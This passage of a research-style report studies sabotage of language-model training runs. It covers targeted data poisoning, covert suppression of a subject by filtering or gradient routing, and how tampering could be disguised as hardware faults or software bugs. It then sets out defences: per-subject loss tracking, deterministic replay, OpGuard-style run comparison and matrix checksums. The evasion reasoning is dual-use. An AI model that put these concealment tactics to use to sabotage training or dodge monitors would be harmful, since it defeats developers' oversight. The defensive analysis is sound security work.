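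If each CIFAR-10 group made up about 1% of the images, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.9 points, two-thirds of it from images outside the targeted group. An attacker who wants a normal average therefore has to worry more about the small drop in accuracy on other images than about the severe drop on the target.

These are also the worst-affected groups out of many, and an attack aimed at a particular subject might be less effective. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that vulnerability varied a lot between groups in census records, even under stronger attacks.

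Language models learn from text without separate labels, so the nearest equivalent of a wrong label is a false document. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested false documents as a safety measure in *Deep Ignorance*. They had an AI model write subtly and blatantly false versions of biology papers, then added these to the last stage of training. The false papers didn't substantially suppress the models' biology knowledge, and training on them often raised scores on biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess answers from superficial clues. Anthropic had earlier reported success with a similar technique, so this failure doesn't rule out the approach, but it does suggest that false text is an unreliable way to suppress a language model's knowledge.

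### Leaving a subject out

Removing true text worked much better. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to build open models with little knowledge of the biology relevant to weapons, and to make that knowledge hard for later users to restore. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,200. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones.

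The researchers tested biology knowledge with four-option questions, on which guessing would score 25%. In another version, they left out the list of options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer.

| Test | No filter | Strictest filter | Milder filter in final stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, options shown | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Biology, options hidden | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
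| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

With the strictest filter, the model kept 58% of its margin over guessing when it could see the answer options, and none when it couldn't. Its general average fell by only half a point. With the milder filter, the general average rose by nearly two points, so an engineer watching only that number would have concluded the model had improved.

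This is strong evidence that missing data can leave a fairly large language model weak in one subject and otherwise normal. But the developers filtered the data openly, as a safety method, in a run they controlled completely. The strictest filter removed about 35 million of the 410 million documents in the main stage. The developers repeated some of the remaining text to keep the number of tokens the same, so the gap would have shown up in a count of distinct documents but not in a token count.

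Some capabilities are much harder to isolate than knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text doesn't reliably prevent toxic behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies. If they are right, an attacker could remove knowledge of virology more easily than the ability to reason, which a model can learn from almost any kind of text.

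Even a narrow topic may overlap with the rest of the data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained small models on children's stories and left out whole topics. A model trained without any stories about deadlines still learned enough from the other stories to do as well on deadline stories as an ordinary model does after 65% of its training.

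The same team trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters on web text, code and scientific papers. The gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data widened with model size on the removed subjects, but stayed small on the others. Removing a subject may therefore harm a frontier model more than small experiments suggest, although a larger gap is also easier to detect.

### Confining a subject to part of the network

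Altered gradients can also separate what a model learns about one subject from the rest. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the developer choose which parameters each piece of text may update. If the model stores its knowledge of virology in one small part of the network, the developer can later delete that part.

The team tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing the gradients for 20 virology-related tokens to a chosen part of the model. Deleting that part raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on general text, so the deletion alone also damaged the model's performance outside virology. The team then trained the model briefly on general text to repair it, and on two virology papers to see how easily the knowledge came back. After that, the loss was 0.182 above its original level on virology and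 0.032 above it on general text.

A rise of 0.032 is several times the variation between random seeds in small models. If virology made up 1% of the text, the overall loss would rise by about 0.034, with only 5% of that coming from virology. As in the poisoned classifiers, most of the increase would come from unintended damage to other capabilities.

Later versions interfere less with the rest of training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, which slowed general learning by 6%. A slowdown of that size could easily go unnoticed in the main loss curve late in a long run. Roland and colleagues tested a related method on four real subjects, each of which supplied about 0.25% of the training tokens. It performed nearly as well as ordinary training on general text, and it matched data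 filtering on both the removed and the retained subjects.

These are also safety methods. Unlike a saboteur, the developer labels the text about the subject and changes the training code openly. The knowledge also stays in the network until the developer deletes or switches off the relevant parameters, so a saboteur who copied the method would have to alter the finished model too. Banerjee points out that anyone who inspects the weights would easily spot those set to zero. Tampering that stopped the model from learning anything from text about a subject would amount to data filtering, so the results of O'Brien and colleagues are a better guide to the damage it could do.

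None of the three teams tried to suppress a capability against a developer's wishes. Their experiments show that altered gradients can help make a language model weak in one area, but not whether an outsider could do this to a large training run without the developer noticing.

### How long the damage lasts

Models are slow to learn knowledge that was filtered out of their pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 further steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, and the models still knew less than the unfiltered one. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text gave them none of this knowledge, but it quickly undid a different safeguard that had suppressed the knowledge only after pre-training.

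Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text a model needed to return to its normal loss on the subject:

| How the researchers had removed biology | Tokens needed to relearn it |
| --- | --- |
| Suppression after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Confining biology to part of the network, then deleting it | 92 million |

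These amounts are tiny compared with a full pre-training run. If biology made up 1% of the 15.1 trillion tokens used to train K2-Horizon's largest model, each 0.06% of the run would contain 92 million biology tokens. The comparison is only rough, because a larger model has more to relearn and fine-tuning differs from pre-training. But it suggests that the damage would largely fade if the tampering stopped midway and the missing text returned.

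The assumption that the suppression persists therefore holds mainly for tampering that continues until near the end of training. This is riskier for the attacker, because engineers have more opportunities to find a malicious change that stays in the code or data for months.

### Gaps in testing and innocent explanations

Like the overall loss, broad benchmarks hide damage to particular capabilities. MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, has 57 topics, and O'Brien and colleagues count four of them as biology. If a model's score on each of those four fell by 20 points, its average across all topics, weighted equally, would fall by only 1.4 points.

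The filtered models did well on biology questions when the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer. A test that lets a model search the web could therefore miss the loss of knowledge. The loss would also matter less to customers whose models can look things up.

A developer is most likely to overlook niche subjects when testing a model. Roland and colleagues used Lisp, an uncommon programming language, to represent a company's private code. A model could lose its knowledge of Lisp and still pass every test in the popular languages. But an attacker usually gains less by sabotaging a niche subject.

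Developers test models closely on some valuable subjects, including the parts of biology and chemistry that could help someone make weapons. But they use those tests to check whether a model knows too much. A surprisingly low score would probably reassure a safety team, and perhaps nobody would ask whether the model should have done better.

A weakness caused by sabotage could also easily be attributed to an overzealous data filter, which could have the same effect. Several developers have said they filter harmful text out of their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how. In one test, a keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant.

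Scores can also change for no obvious reason. Two of the filtered models differed by 6.8 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, although the only planned difference between them was the biology filter in the final stage of training. That gap is nearly as large as the 7.6-point drop that the strictest filter caused on the biology questions with visible options. Banerjee adds that developers in a hurry may skip checks even when they have the information to detect tampering.

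So the argument is plausible for factual subjects if the tampering continues for long enough and the developer watches only averages. It is much weaker for general skills, and it largely fails if somebody tests the model on the affected subject.

### Measuring each subject separately

The simplest defence is to report the loss by subject. The developer keeps a fixed sample of text on each subject out of training and computes the loss on it at every saved checkpoint. If the losses on individual tokens had a standard deviation of about 3 and were independent, a sample of a million tokens would give a standard error of 0.003. Tokens from the same document are related, so the true error would be larger, but it should still be far below 0.3.

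The developer also needs to know what the loss should be for each subject. Engineers can forecast this by training smaller models on the same mix of data, fitting a curve to their losses, and extending it to the full size. The small runs need trusted code and data, because if a filter secretly removed chemistry from all of them, the forecast would predict a high chemistry loss and the sabotaged full run would appear normal.

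A rise of 0.05 might be trivial in one subject and serious in another. Roland and colleagues make subjects comparable with a measure called the compute ratio:

compute ratio = (steps an ordinary run needs to reach the tested model's loss on the subject) / (steps in the full ordinary run)

A ratio of 0.5 means that the model predicts text on the subject only as well as an ordinary model halfway through training.

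Checking many subjects creates false alarms. Suppose a developer tracks 200 subjects, and the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed. If an alarm goes off whenever a loss is two standard deviations above its forecast, about five healthy subjects will trigger it at every check. At four standard deviations, about one false alarm will occur every 160 checks. If the standard deviation is 0.03, a rise of 0.3 is ten standard deviations and would trigger the alarm at either threshold.

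Older checkpoints can then show when the problem began. Most of the checkpoints that the K2 Team kept were 5,000 steps apart. With that spacing, measuring the loss on a subject at each checkpoint would narrow the start of a visible gap to a 5,000-step interval, and engineers could examine the changes to code and data in that period.

The average loss on a subject can still understate damage to the few tokens that carry facts. Shilov and colleagues checked individual tokens for this reason, and found that the loss had risen broadly across biology text. Regular capability tests are another check if they have enough questions. A score of around 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points on the 868 multiple-choice biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues used, but about 5 points on a test of 100 questions. Developers could easily miss a drop of 7.6 points on the shorter test. They should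 also compare these scores with forecasts from smaller runs, and include questions that the model has to answer without answer options or a web search.

Automatic removal of suspicious training data is less dependable. Jagielski and colleagues tested a defence called TRIM, which discards examples with high loss, on a model that classified faces. TRIM eliminated a 48-point drop in accuracy for one group, but another group's drop rose from 24 points to 26. A different defence flagged every poisoned example in one test, but it discarded a quarter of the training data and reduced the targeted group's drop only from 22 points to 19.

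Jagielski and colleagues also prove that if a learner makes its decisions separately for each group, an attack no larger than the average group can defeat any purely automatic defence. The proof doesn't apply when people supply outside information, so they suggest using a diverse, carefully annotated validation set. Such a set protects only the subjects that somebody thought to include. To find weaknesses in other subjects, a developer could automatically group held-out text by similarity, much as they did to choose their targets, and look for any group whose loss is unexpectedly high.

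## Whether sabotage can pass for a fault

Engineers who notice a loss spike or a weak test score still have to decide what caused it. A saboteur could escape detection, even after doing visible damage, if the engineers settled on an innocent explanation. Reports from large training runs suggest this could happen, but they also describe in detail how broken hardware behaves, and most tampering would behave differently. An ordinary software bug would be much harder to tell apart from sabotage.

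### The argument for disguise

The argument has four premises:

1. Anomalies are common in large training runs.
2. A single anomaly is usually ambiguous, because different causes produce the same symptom.
3. Engineers look for honest causes first.
4. An attacker can keep the effects of tampering within the range of honest anomalies.

If all four hold, engineers will probably attribute an act of sabotage to a fault and carry on.

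*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) describes a Google training run that hardware failures interrupted several times an hour. Whenever a step's metrics looked suspicious, the system repeated the step using deterministic replay, which gives bit-for-bit the same result on healthy hardware. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption. At those rates, a run of 100,000 steps would have 250 suspicious steps, and only 15 of them would have a confirmed hardware cause.

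The team doesn't say what caused the rest. Most were probably ordinary fluctuations, but an error in shared code would end up in the same group, because the repeated step would give the same wrong result. Replays and rollbacks for debugging the model repeated far more work, making up around 4.5% of all steps computed.

Single anomalies are ambiguous partly because engineers can rarely afford to repeat a large job in full, and a smaller test can mislead them. Zheng and colleagues compared runs on 64 GPUs, with and without a hardware fault, to a run on 128 healthy GPUs. The change in cluster size altered the loss more than the fault did. Warnings about hardware can be unclear too. ByteDance's AEGIS system raised 21 warnings about workers whose numerical errors were far larger than their peers'. Lei and colleagues traced 11 of them to GPUs with reproducible faults. Six came from the one GPU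 whose fault nobody could reproduce, and three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are more common.

Engineers tend to assume that failures are accidental. At ByteDance, they often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspected a GPU. *L4* (2025) sorts the causes of 428 failed language-model training jobs into hardware, user, platform and framework faults. None of these categories is meant for deliberate interference, so a developer who used them would probably record an employee's malicious change as a user fault. This is no reason to think that any of the 428 failures was sabotage.

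Engineers are getting faster at finding accidental causes, though. ByteDance now checks for faulty hardware first when the loss spikes, and its offline debugging time has fallen from several days to under an hour. Google finds most intermittently faulty chips within minutes. Engineers who can rule out hardware that quickly have more time to examine the code and data.

The fourth premise has some experimental support. Zheng and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the values in a model's calculations, by 1% in one run and by 10% in another. The loss initially differed by less than 5% from that of an unmodified run, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. A 5% difference is much larger than the variation between random seeds, but engineers normally have no unmodified run to compare with. When the team injected faults into training, monitoring the loss caught only 16% of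 them, after an average of 127 steps, and monitoring the gradient norm caught 17%, after an average of 109 steps.

Those errors were random. An attacker who chose them carefully, as in *A Little Is Enough*, could do more harm and still pass a defence that checks each parameter separately and keeps no record of earlier steps.

### How broken hardware behaves

The main objection to the argument is that faulty GPUs behave in a recognisable way. Every incident that AEGIS detected recurred on the same GPU, the errors varied between identical runs, and incidents became rarer as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

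Sometimes the errors follow the layout of the chip. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a single execution unit, a small block of circuits inside a GPU. The wrong values appeared at regular intervals in a 768 by 2,048 table of results, mostly in groups of four neighbours. They occurred only when the unit used its matrix circuits, while its vector circuits gave correct results for the same inputs. There is no obvious reason why altered training code would produce such a pattern.

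But an error that never recurs doesn't prove tampering, because healthy chips occasionally produce errors too, which engineers often attribute to cosmic rays or temperature. The finding that every fault recurs also depends partly on how the team counted, since the 18 confirmed incidents exclude the suspicious GPU whose fault they couldn't reproduce.

Errors caused by tampering with shared code would usually recur on healthy machines. An early example of such tampering is fast16, malware from 2005 that altered the results of high-precision engineering calculations. According to The Hacker News (2026), researchers at the security company SentinelOne concluded that it spread between computers so that an entire facility would get equivalent wrong results. Tom's Hardware's *Decades-old pre-Stuxnet cyber sabotage tool breaks cover* likewise describes the errors as subtle but reproducible. A victim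 who checked a result on another computer in the facility would find that the two agreed. But that agreement would also make a hardware fault unlikely, because separate chips rarely make the same mistake unless they share a design flaw.

An attacker could instead confine the errors to one machine, which would look quite like a faulty GPU. Engineers would then remove the machine and the harm would stop. If the attacker kept moving to other machines, the number of apparent faults would soon be unusually high. ByteDance found 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one every 11 days on 10,000 GPUs. If faults were independent, three new faulty GPUs would turn up on the same day about once in 9,000 days. Faults aren't fully independent, because a bad batch of chips or a cooling problem can affect several GPUs at once, so engineers would have to rule out those causes before suspecting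 sabotage.

Tampering may also push the model consistently in a harmful direction, which random hardware errors would not be expected to do. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* considers training methods that ignore which worker sent which gradient from one step to the next. It proves that, on at least one training problem, an attacker who makes small, coordinated shifts over time will leave any such method with an error it can't remove. To detect this kind of attack, a developer therefore needs records of the same workers over many steps.

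Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested a defence that tracked the sum of each worker's gradients over time. A malicious worker behaved honestly for half a pass through the training data, then started to bias its gradients. From that point, its sum moved away from a typical worker's much faster than the honest workers' sums did, and the defence soon caught it.

### Why a software bug is a better disguise

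A bug in shared code can also repeat on healthy machines, persist after engineers replace a GPU, and push the model steadily in the wrong direction. The table compares what engineers could expect to see under four explanations. E marks evidence from real training runs or experiments, and I marks an inference from how the cause works.

| Test or observation | Hardware fault | Software bug | Optimization instability | Tampering with shared code or data |
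| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the run on the same machines | Errors come and go (E) | Usually fails at the same point (E) | Spike often returns near the same step (E) | Usually gives the same wrong result (I) |
| Repeat the same step on healthy machines | Error disappears (E) | Error usually remains (I) | Spike remains (I) | Error usually remains (I) |
| Remove the suspect machine | Trouble stops (E) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) | No effect (I) |
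| Return to older code | No effect (I) | Trouble stops if the bug is new (E) | No effect unless the settings change (I) | Trouble stops if the change is new and in that code (I) |
| Skip the current batch | May help, because many faults depend on the input (I) | Helps if the batch set off the bug (I) | Often helps, at least for a while (E) | Helps only if the harm comes from that batch (I) |
| Track errors over many steps | No steady harmful direction (I) | Direction may be steady (I) | No steady harmful direction (I) | Steady direction in attacks that slow learning (E, small simulations) |

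Nearly every entry for tampering is an inference, because there are too few public cases to measure. The evidence for the other causes also has exceptions. For example, the software bug that AEGIS misclassified as a hardware fault made two runs of the same calculation disagree, which is how engineers normally recognise a bad chip.

The entries for bugs and tampering are almost the same, so repeating calculations can rule out a hardware fault but can't establish intent. To judge intent, engineers need to know who changed the code, who reviewed the change, and whether its stated purpose matches what it does. A wrong sign in a formula could easily be a mistake, but code that behaves correctly only when someone is testing it would be much harder to explain as one.

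Tampering that made a model less stable could pass for ordinary optimization instability. The best evidence of intent would be the record of who changed the model's design or settings, and why.

### How much suspicion an anomaly deserves

Bayes' rule shows how much an anomaly should change a developer's mind:

odds of sabotage after = odds before × (chance of the anomaly under sabotage / chance without sabotage)

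Suppose, for illustration, that someone sabotages one training run in 1,000. Each week, a sabotaged run has an 80% chance of an anomaly that engineers can't explain, and an honest run has a 20% chance. After one week with such an anomaly, the odds of sabotage are 1/999 × 0.8/0.2 = 4/999, so the probability is about 0.4%. An engineer who assumed the run was honest would be right about 249 times in 250.

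Each further bad week multiplies the odds by four. After five in a row, the probability of sabotage would be 51%.

But this treats the anomalies in an honest run as unrelated accidents, when one undiscovered bug or unstable setting could cause them all. Suppose that 5% of runs contain such a hidden fault, and that it causes unexplained anomalies as often as sabotage does. The results are very different:

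| Bad weeks in a row | Sabotage, if honest anomalies are unrelated | Sabotage, if hidden faults exist | Hidden honest fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 17% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 1.5% | 76% |
| 5 | 51% | 1.9% | 96% |

After five bad weeks, something is almost certainly wrong with the run. But the probability of sabotage cannot exceed 2%, however long the anomalies continue, because hidden faults are 50 times as common and equally likely to cause them.

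To become more confident that the cause is sabotage, engineers need evidence that fits sabotage better than it fits a bug. Suppose that after the fifth week they find a change to the training code that nobody admits making. If this discovery is 100 times as likely in a sabotaged run as in one without sabotage, the probability of sabotage rises from 1.9% to 66%.

The estimated probability of sabotage depends heavily on the rate assumed at the start, and there is no reliable estimate of the actual rate. If someone sabotaged one run in 100, repeated anomalies could raise the probability that a given run was sabotaged to 17%, and the unexplained code change would then raise it to 95%. A developer with determined rivals could reasonably assume a higher starting rate than a university laboratory.

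### Damage and concealment

An attacker who wants to do more damage usually has to accept a greater risk of discovery, as the full set of CIFAR-10 tests that Allen-Zhu and colleagues ran on SafeguardSGD illustrates. The baseline accuracy, with only honest gradients, was 91.7%.

| What the malicious workers sent | Workers caught | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients computed with wrong labels | None | 92.4% |
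| Gradients from 1,000 steps earlier | None | 91.4% |
| Reversed gradients at 0.6 times their size | None | 89.3% |
| Reversed gradients at 0.7 times their size | 0 to 4, depending on the run | 92.1% |
| Reversed gradients at full size | All 4 | 92.1% |
| Gradients biased by 0.3 standard deviations | All 4 | 91.8% |

The attacks with wrong labels and old gradients escaped detection but did almost no harm. Undetected attacks did more harm on the harder CIFAR-100 task, so the trade-off between stealth and harm protects some models much better than others.

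Without a detector of this kind, an attacker can hide harm in a single result if it falls roughly within the normal variation between random seeds. But a rise in loss that small, such as 0.003, lowers the model's quality only slightly.

The harm is more serious if it accumulates, as it would if altered code stayed in a shared library and added 0.003 to the loss of every model a developer trained. The seed variation in the OpenEuroLLM experiments was 0.0027. With that variation, comparing ten affected small runs with ten clean ones would give a standard error of 0.0027 × √(2/10), or about 0.0012, so the difference would be about 2.5 standard errors. With 20 runs of each kind, it would be about 3.5. The developer could therefore detect a small but persistent effect if it had clean runs for comparison.

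The trade-off between damage and concealment is also weak because the loss curve is a poor measure of damage, as it is with capability suppression and the query and key errors studied by Xia and colleagues.

Engineers can use a lot of computing to find the cause of even a harmless anomaly. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much it would take to find a faulty GPU by repeatedly replaying the training. If the fault visibly affected the loss once in 100 steps, retraining would take 0.11% of the computing needed for the full run and debugging would take 2.9%. If it did so once in 10,000 steps, retraining would take 1.5% and debugging about 290%. No sensible developer would use nearly three times the computing of a full run to find one GPU, and ByteDance's newer system avoids most of this work. But a developer without such a system could lose more computing to the search than to the errors, which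 would help an attacker who wanted to cause delay.

### Detection, intent and attribution

Engineers can tell that something is wrong with a training run, and often repair it, without knowing whether anyone caused the problem deliberately, or who did. Wan and colleagues describe how ByteDance's system removes a whole group of machines from a job (for example, eight at a time in a run on 9,600 GPUs), even though typically only one or two are faulty. Training then resumes while engineers look for the faulty ones offline.

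Removing a group of eight machines before finding the cause of a fault is sensible, because thousands of GPUs would otherwise stand idle. If someone had tampered with one of the machines, removing the group would also end the harm. But a routine repair might then erase the altered software, and the engineers would record another hardware fault. Returning to an older version of the code could likewise remove a malicious change before anyone had read it. To find the cause, a developer has to save the affected machine's software, the code, the data and the logs before making repairs.

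Finding the physical cause of an error can take a lot of work even when nobody is trying to hide it. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a faulty processor at Meta that gave wrong answers for particular values. The fault did not show up in the system logs or health data. Engineers started with 430,000 lines of code that reproduced it and reduced them to 60. This showed which calculation went wrong, but determining whether someone had intended an error would require different evidence.

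Criminal investigators face a similar problem when a hospital has an unexpected number of deaths. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) points out that in most murder cases it is clear that someone killed the victim, whereas in these hospital cases investigators must also consider whether the patients died of natural causes. Britain's Royal Statistical Society, which published the report, has major concerns about using a surprising series of deaths as evidence in a criminal investigation. In one such case, discussed in *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021), the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk received a life sentence for murder before a court declared her innocent in 2010.

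A developer could make the same mistake about an engineer who happened to be present when things went wrong. Suppose that five engineers take equal turns on call during a run with ten unrelated failures. The chance that a particular engineer is on call for at least six of them is 0.6%, which looks suspicious. But the chance that this happens to one of the five is 3.2%, and the chance that it happens at least once in 30 such runs is 62%. Engineers who take more shifts, or who look after the least stable jobs, will be present for failures even more often.

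Records of code changes and logins are better evidence, but they identify an account, not necessarily the person using it. If an outsider stole an engineer's password, the records would point to the engineer. If the developer then fixed the damage and dismissed the engineer, the attacker would be free to try again.

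## Checks that expose corrupted training, whatever its cause

A developer can detect a wrong calculation, and often stop it from harming the model, without knowing whether a person or a faulty chip caused it. Today's checks were built mainly for hardware faults and software bugs. They add little overhead and find errors that don't show up in the loss curve. Most of them compare two results that should be identical, so they fail if an attacker has altered both in the same way.

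### Making a run repeatable

An exact comparison is useful only if healthy machines always produce identical results. Deterministic training makes this possible by making random choices, such as the order of the data, repeatable. Zheng and colleagues report that ByteDance engineers fix the random seeds, the order in which each GPU adds numbers, and the order in which workers combine their gradients. They also stop the network software from choosing a new route when a connection slows down, because that could change the order in which gradients are combined.

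The settings that make a training run repeatable stay on throughout training, since a replay with different settings wouldn't repeat the original calculation. ByteDance measured a difference of less than 0.01% in the time per step with these settings on, and debugging took 70% less time. Its engineers rewrote several operations to get this result, so a developer who relied on standard software might see a larger slowdown.

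Repeatability also helps engineers check routine code changes. According to Wan and colleagues, ByteDance's engineers sometimes deliberately restart a job from a few steps back and check that the new code reproduces the old loss bit for bit. The only extra computation is the repeated steps. This check could expose a malicious change hidden in an update meant to speed up training, provided the change takes effect during those steps. It can't help with an update meant to change the results, such as a new learning rate.

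### Replay on two halves of the cluster

ByteDance's replay system, SDCHunter, starts when something looks wrong, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash. It then works as follows:

1. It reloads the latest checkpoint, divides the copies of the model into two halves, and gives both halves the same batches.
2. Each copy of the model is spread over a chain of machines that hold a few layers each. The system computes a fingerprint, a short number derived from a large set of values, of the results that pass from one link of the chain to the next.
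3. It compares the fingerprints from the two halves. If one group of machines disagrees with the others, it removes that group, and training resumes without it.
4. It later replays the bad step on the suspicious group and on a healthy one, this time taking fingerprints of every intermediate result. The first difference identifies the operation and the GPU.

If two groups disagree, the system adds a third on spare machines to break the tie. The first three stages replay fewer than 100 steps, and training resumes within an hour. Finding the GPU takes less than another hour and doesn't delay training.

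Zheng and colleagues report that the fingerprints slow the replay, not the whole training run, by about 3%. In their tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, the slowdown ranged from 1.1% to 3.9%. Taking fingerprints after every operation would have added 684%, so the system does that only for the small group already under suspicion.

SDCHunter had handled 40 production incidents when the team submitted the paper, which elsewhere gives the figure as 40 defective GPUs. It caught 91% of the faults that the researchers injected, in three steps on average, while loss monitoring caught 16%.

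Even against ordinary faults, the system does nothing until another alarm goes off, and a short replay can miss a rare error. If a GPU makes an error in one step out of 1,000, a replay of 100 steps has only about a 10% chance of catching it. Zheng and colleagues report that SDCHunter detected every GPU they had confirmed as defective, but a defective GPU that computed correctly in every replay would have been hard to confirm.

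### Finding the first difference between two runs

A bug in shared code can corrupt both halves of the cluster, so engineers sometimes need a separate run to compare against. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another system in use at ByteDance, which compares a suspicious run with a second run that should compute the same thing. The second run can use an older release of the code, different settings, or different training software.

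OpGuard first runs both programs for a few steps to find operations they share, such as attention layers. It then records fingerprints of those operations' inputs and outputs during training. Finally, it lines up the two records, allowing for small differences in order, and reports the first operation whose results differ by even one bit.

In one run on about a thousand GPUs, an alert came after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days repeating experiments and swapping parts of the program without finding the cause. With OpGuard, engineers found it in about 15 minutes. It was a timing error in the code that updates the model's table of word representations, and it corrupted a few rows when certain rare patterns of tokens occurred. The faulty code was part of PyTorch, a standard open-source library, and had been there for seven years. When the run first diverged from a correct one,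 at step 3,081, the losses differed by only 0.00001.

OpGuard has three modes. The times in the table are relative to normal training:

| Mode | What it checks | Time per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous hardware check | Selected exchanges between machines | 1.00 to 1.01 |
| Usual debugging mode | Most operations, except a few trusted ones | 1.25 to 1.45 |
| Full debugging mode | Every shared operation | 1.8 to 1.95 |

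The debugging figures leave out the resources used by the reference run, and the 15 minutes covers only the time engineers spent looking at the result, not the machine time needed to produce it.

ByteDance's engineers used the system on 20 production failures, and it helped diagnose all of them. Its hardware check also found 21 faulty machines that had passed the manufacturers' tests. Engineers typically see between two and ten harmless differences with a new model or type of machine, such as unused memory with arbitrary contents, and write a rule to ignore each one. Anyone who could add rules could hide a real difference, so the rules need the same protection as the training code.

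OpGuard can compare only the parts the two runs share. In one case, an error in preparing the data changed the model's inputs, so the first operation OpGuard could compare was already wrong. In another, a fault appeared on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the replay left out the faulty machine.

### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Replay repeats whole steps, whereas a checksum can test a single calculation while training continues. Most of the work in training a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If C = AB, and **1** is a column of ones, then:

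C**1** = A(B**1**)

Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. The left side therefore uses the finished product, while the right side gets the same totals without it. Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those totals also gives 41 and 93:

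1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If a faulty chip returns 23 instead of 22, the first row adds up to 42 and the check fails. The same check on the columns would show that the error is in the second column. Two errors that cancel, such as +1 and −1 in the same row, would pass the row check.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, and the row check takes about 4n². With n = 4,096, the check adds 0.05% to the arithmetic, but the actual overhead is higher because the numbers also have to be moved through memory.

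### How rounding hides errors

Language models usually store the results of these multiplications in BF16. Suppose one row of the correct product is 300.9, 304.9, 308.9 and 312.9. BF16 rounds each of these values to an even whole number. The right side of the checksum gives the correct total, 1,227.6. Suppose a faulty chip turns 304.9 into 307.9.

| | Healthy chip | Faulty chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
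| Stored row | 300, 304, 308, 312 | 300, 308, 308, 312 |
| Total of the stored row | 1,224 | 1,228 |
| Mismatch, using the stored row | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Mismatch, adding the row before rounding | 0 | 3.0 |

With the stored numbers, the healthy chip looks worse than the faulty one. Real rows have thousands of entries, and their rounding errors add up. For 4,096 entries of this size, the mismatch on a healthy chip would typically be about 37, which would hide an error of 3. A limit strict enough to catch the fault would therefore raise constant false alarms.

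Storing a matrix product in 16 bits destroys the evidence of corruption. GPUs normally add up each entry of the product in 32 bits before rounding it, and AEGIS, ByteDance's continuous checking system, computes its checksums before that rounding.

Lei and colleagues compared 32-bit and 16-bit checksums by injecting errors about as large as the usual mismatch in the 32-bit ones. The 32-bit checksums caught 98% of these errors, while the 16-bit checksums caught none. The 16-bit checksums matched that rate only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times larger, and in production they never located a fault.

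### Sense first, confirm later

Even a good checksum gives some false alarms, and repeating every suspicious multiplication immediately would slow training, so AEGIS works in two stages. It runs a quick check right after a calculation and, if the result looks suspicious, saves just enough data to repeat part of the calculation. A GPU repeats that part later, when it would otherwise be waiting for results from another machine. AEGIS reports a fault only if the repeated result doesn't match the original bit for bit.

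The limit above which a mismatch counts as suspicious rises automatically after an alarm, for example by doubling, and falls again after a period without alarms. This keeps the number of repetitions manageable when normal rounding errors grow.

Attention layers have their own checksum, which works because each row of P, the table of attention weights, adds up to 1. The training code computes the gradient dV from another gradient, dO, using dV = PᵀdO, where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. Each column of dV must therefore have the same total as the matching column of dO. For example, if P has rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) and dO is the single column (1, 2), then dV is the column (1.5, 1.5), and both add up to 3.

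The check detects an error that changes the sum of the attention weights. But it still passes if a query or key is already wrong when it reaches the attention layer, so the multiplications that produce queries and keys need a checksum too.

AEGIS also checks computations that training already repeats. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them when calculating gradients. AEGIS fingerprints the original and recomputed results and compares the fingerprints. This caught 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance, while checksums and the related warnings caught the other six.

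When it checked every multiplication, AEGIS slowed training by an average of 1.6% in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, or 2.35% with fuller coverage of the gradients. ByteDance reduced the slowdown in production to 0.86% by applying the checksums to only a random sample of calculations. Sampling will probably still catch a GPU that keeps making mistakes, but it can easily miss a single error. AEGIS also doesn't check some smaller operations, which is how it missed one faulty GPU.

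Developers who can't modify their multiplication software can instead use the method in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026), which checks a multiplication after it has finished but before rounding, and can locate several errors at once. The check took 0.78 to 3.06 milliseconds, for multiplications that took 0.35 to 12.47 milliseconds. This is far more overhead than AEGIS adds, particularly for small matrices.

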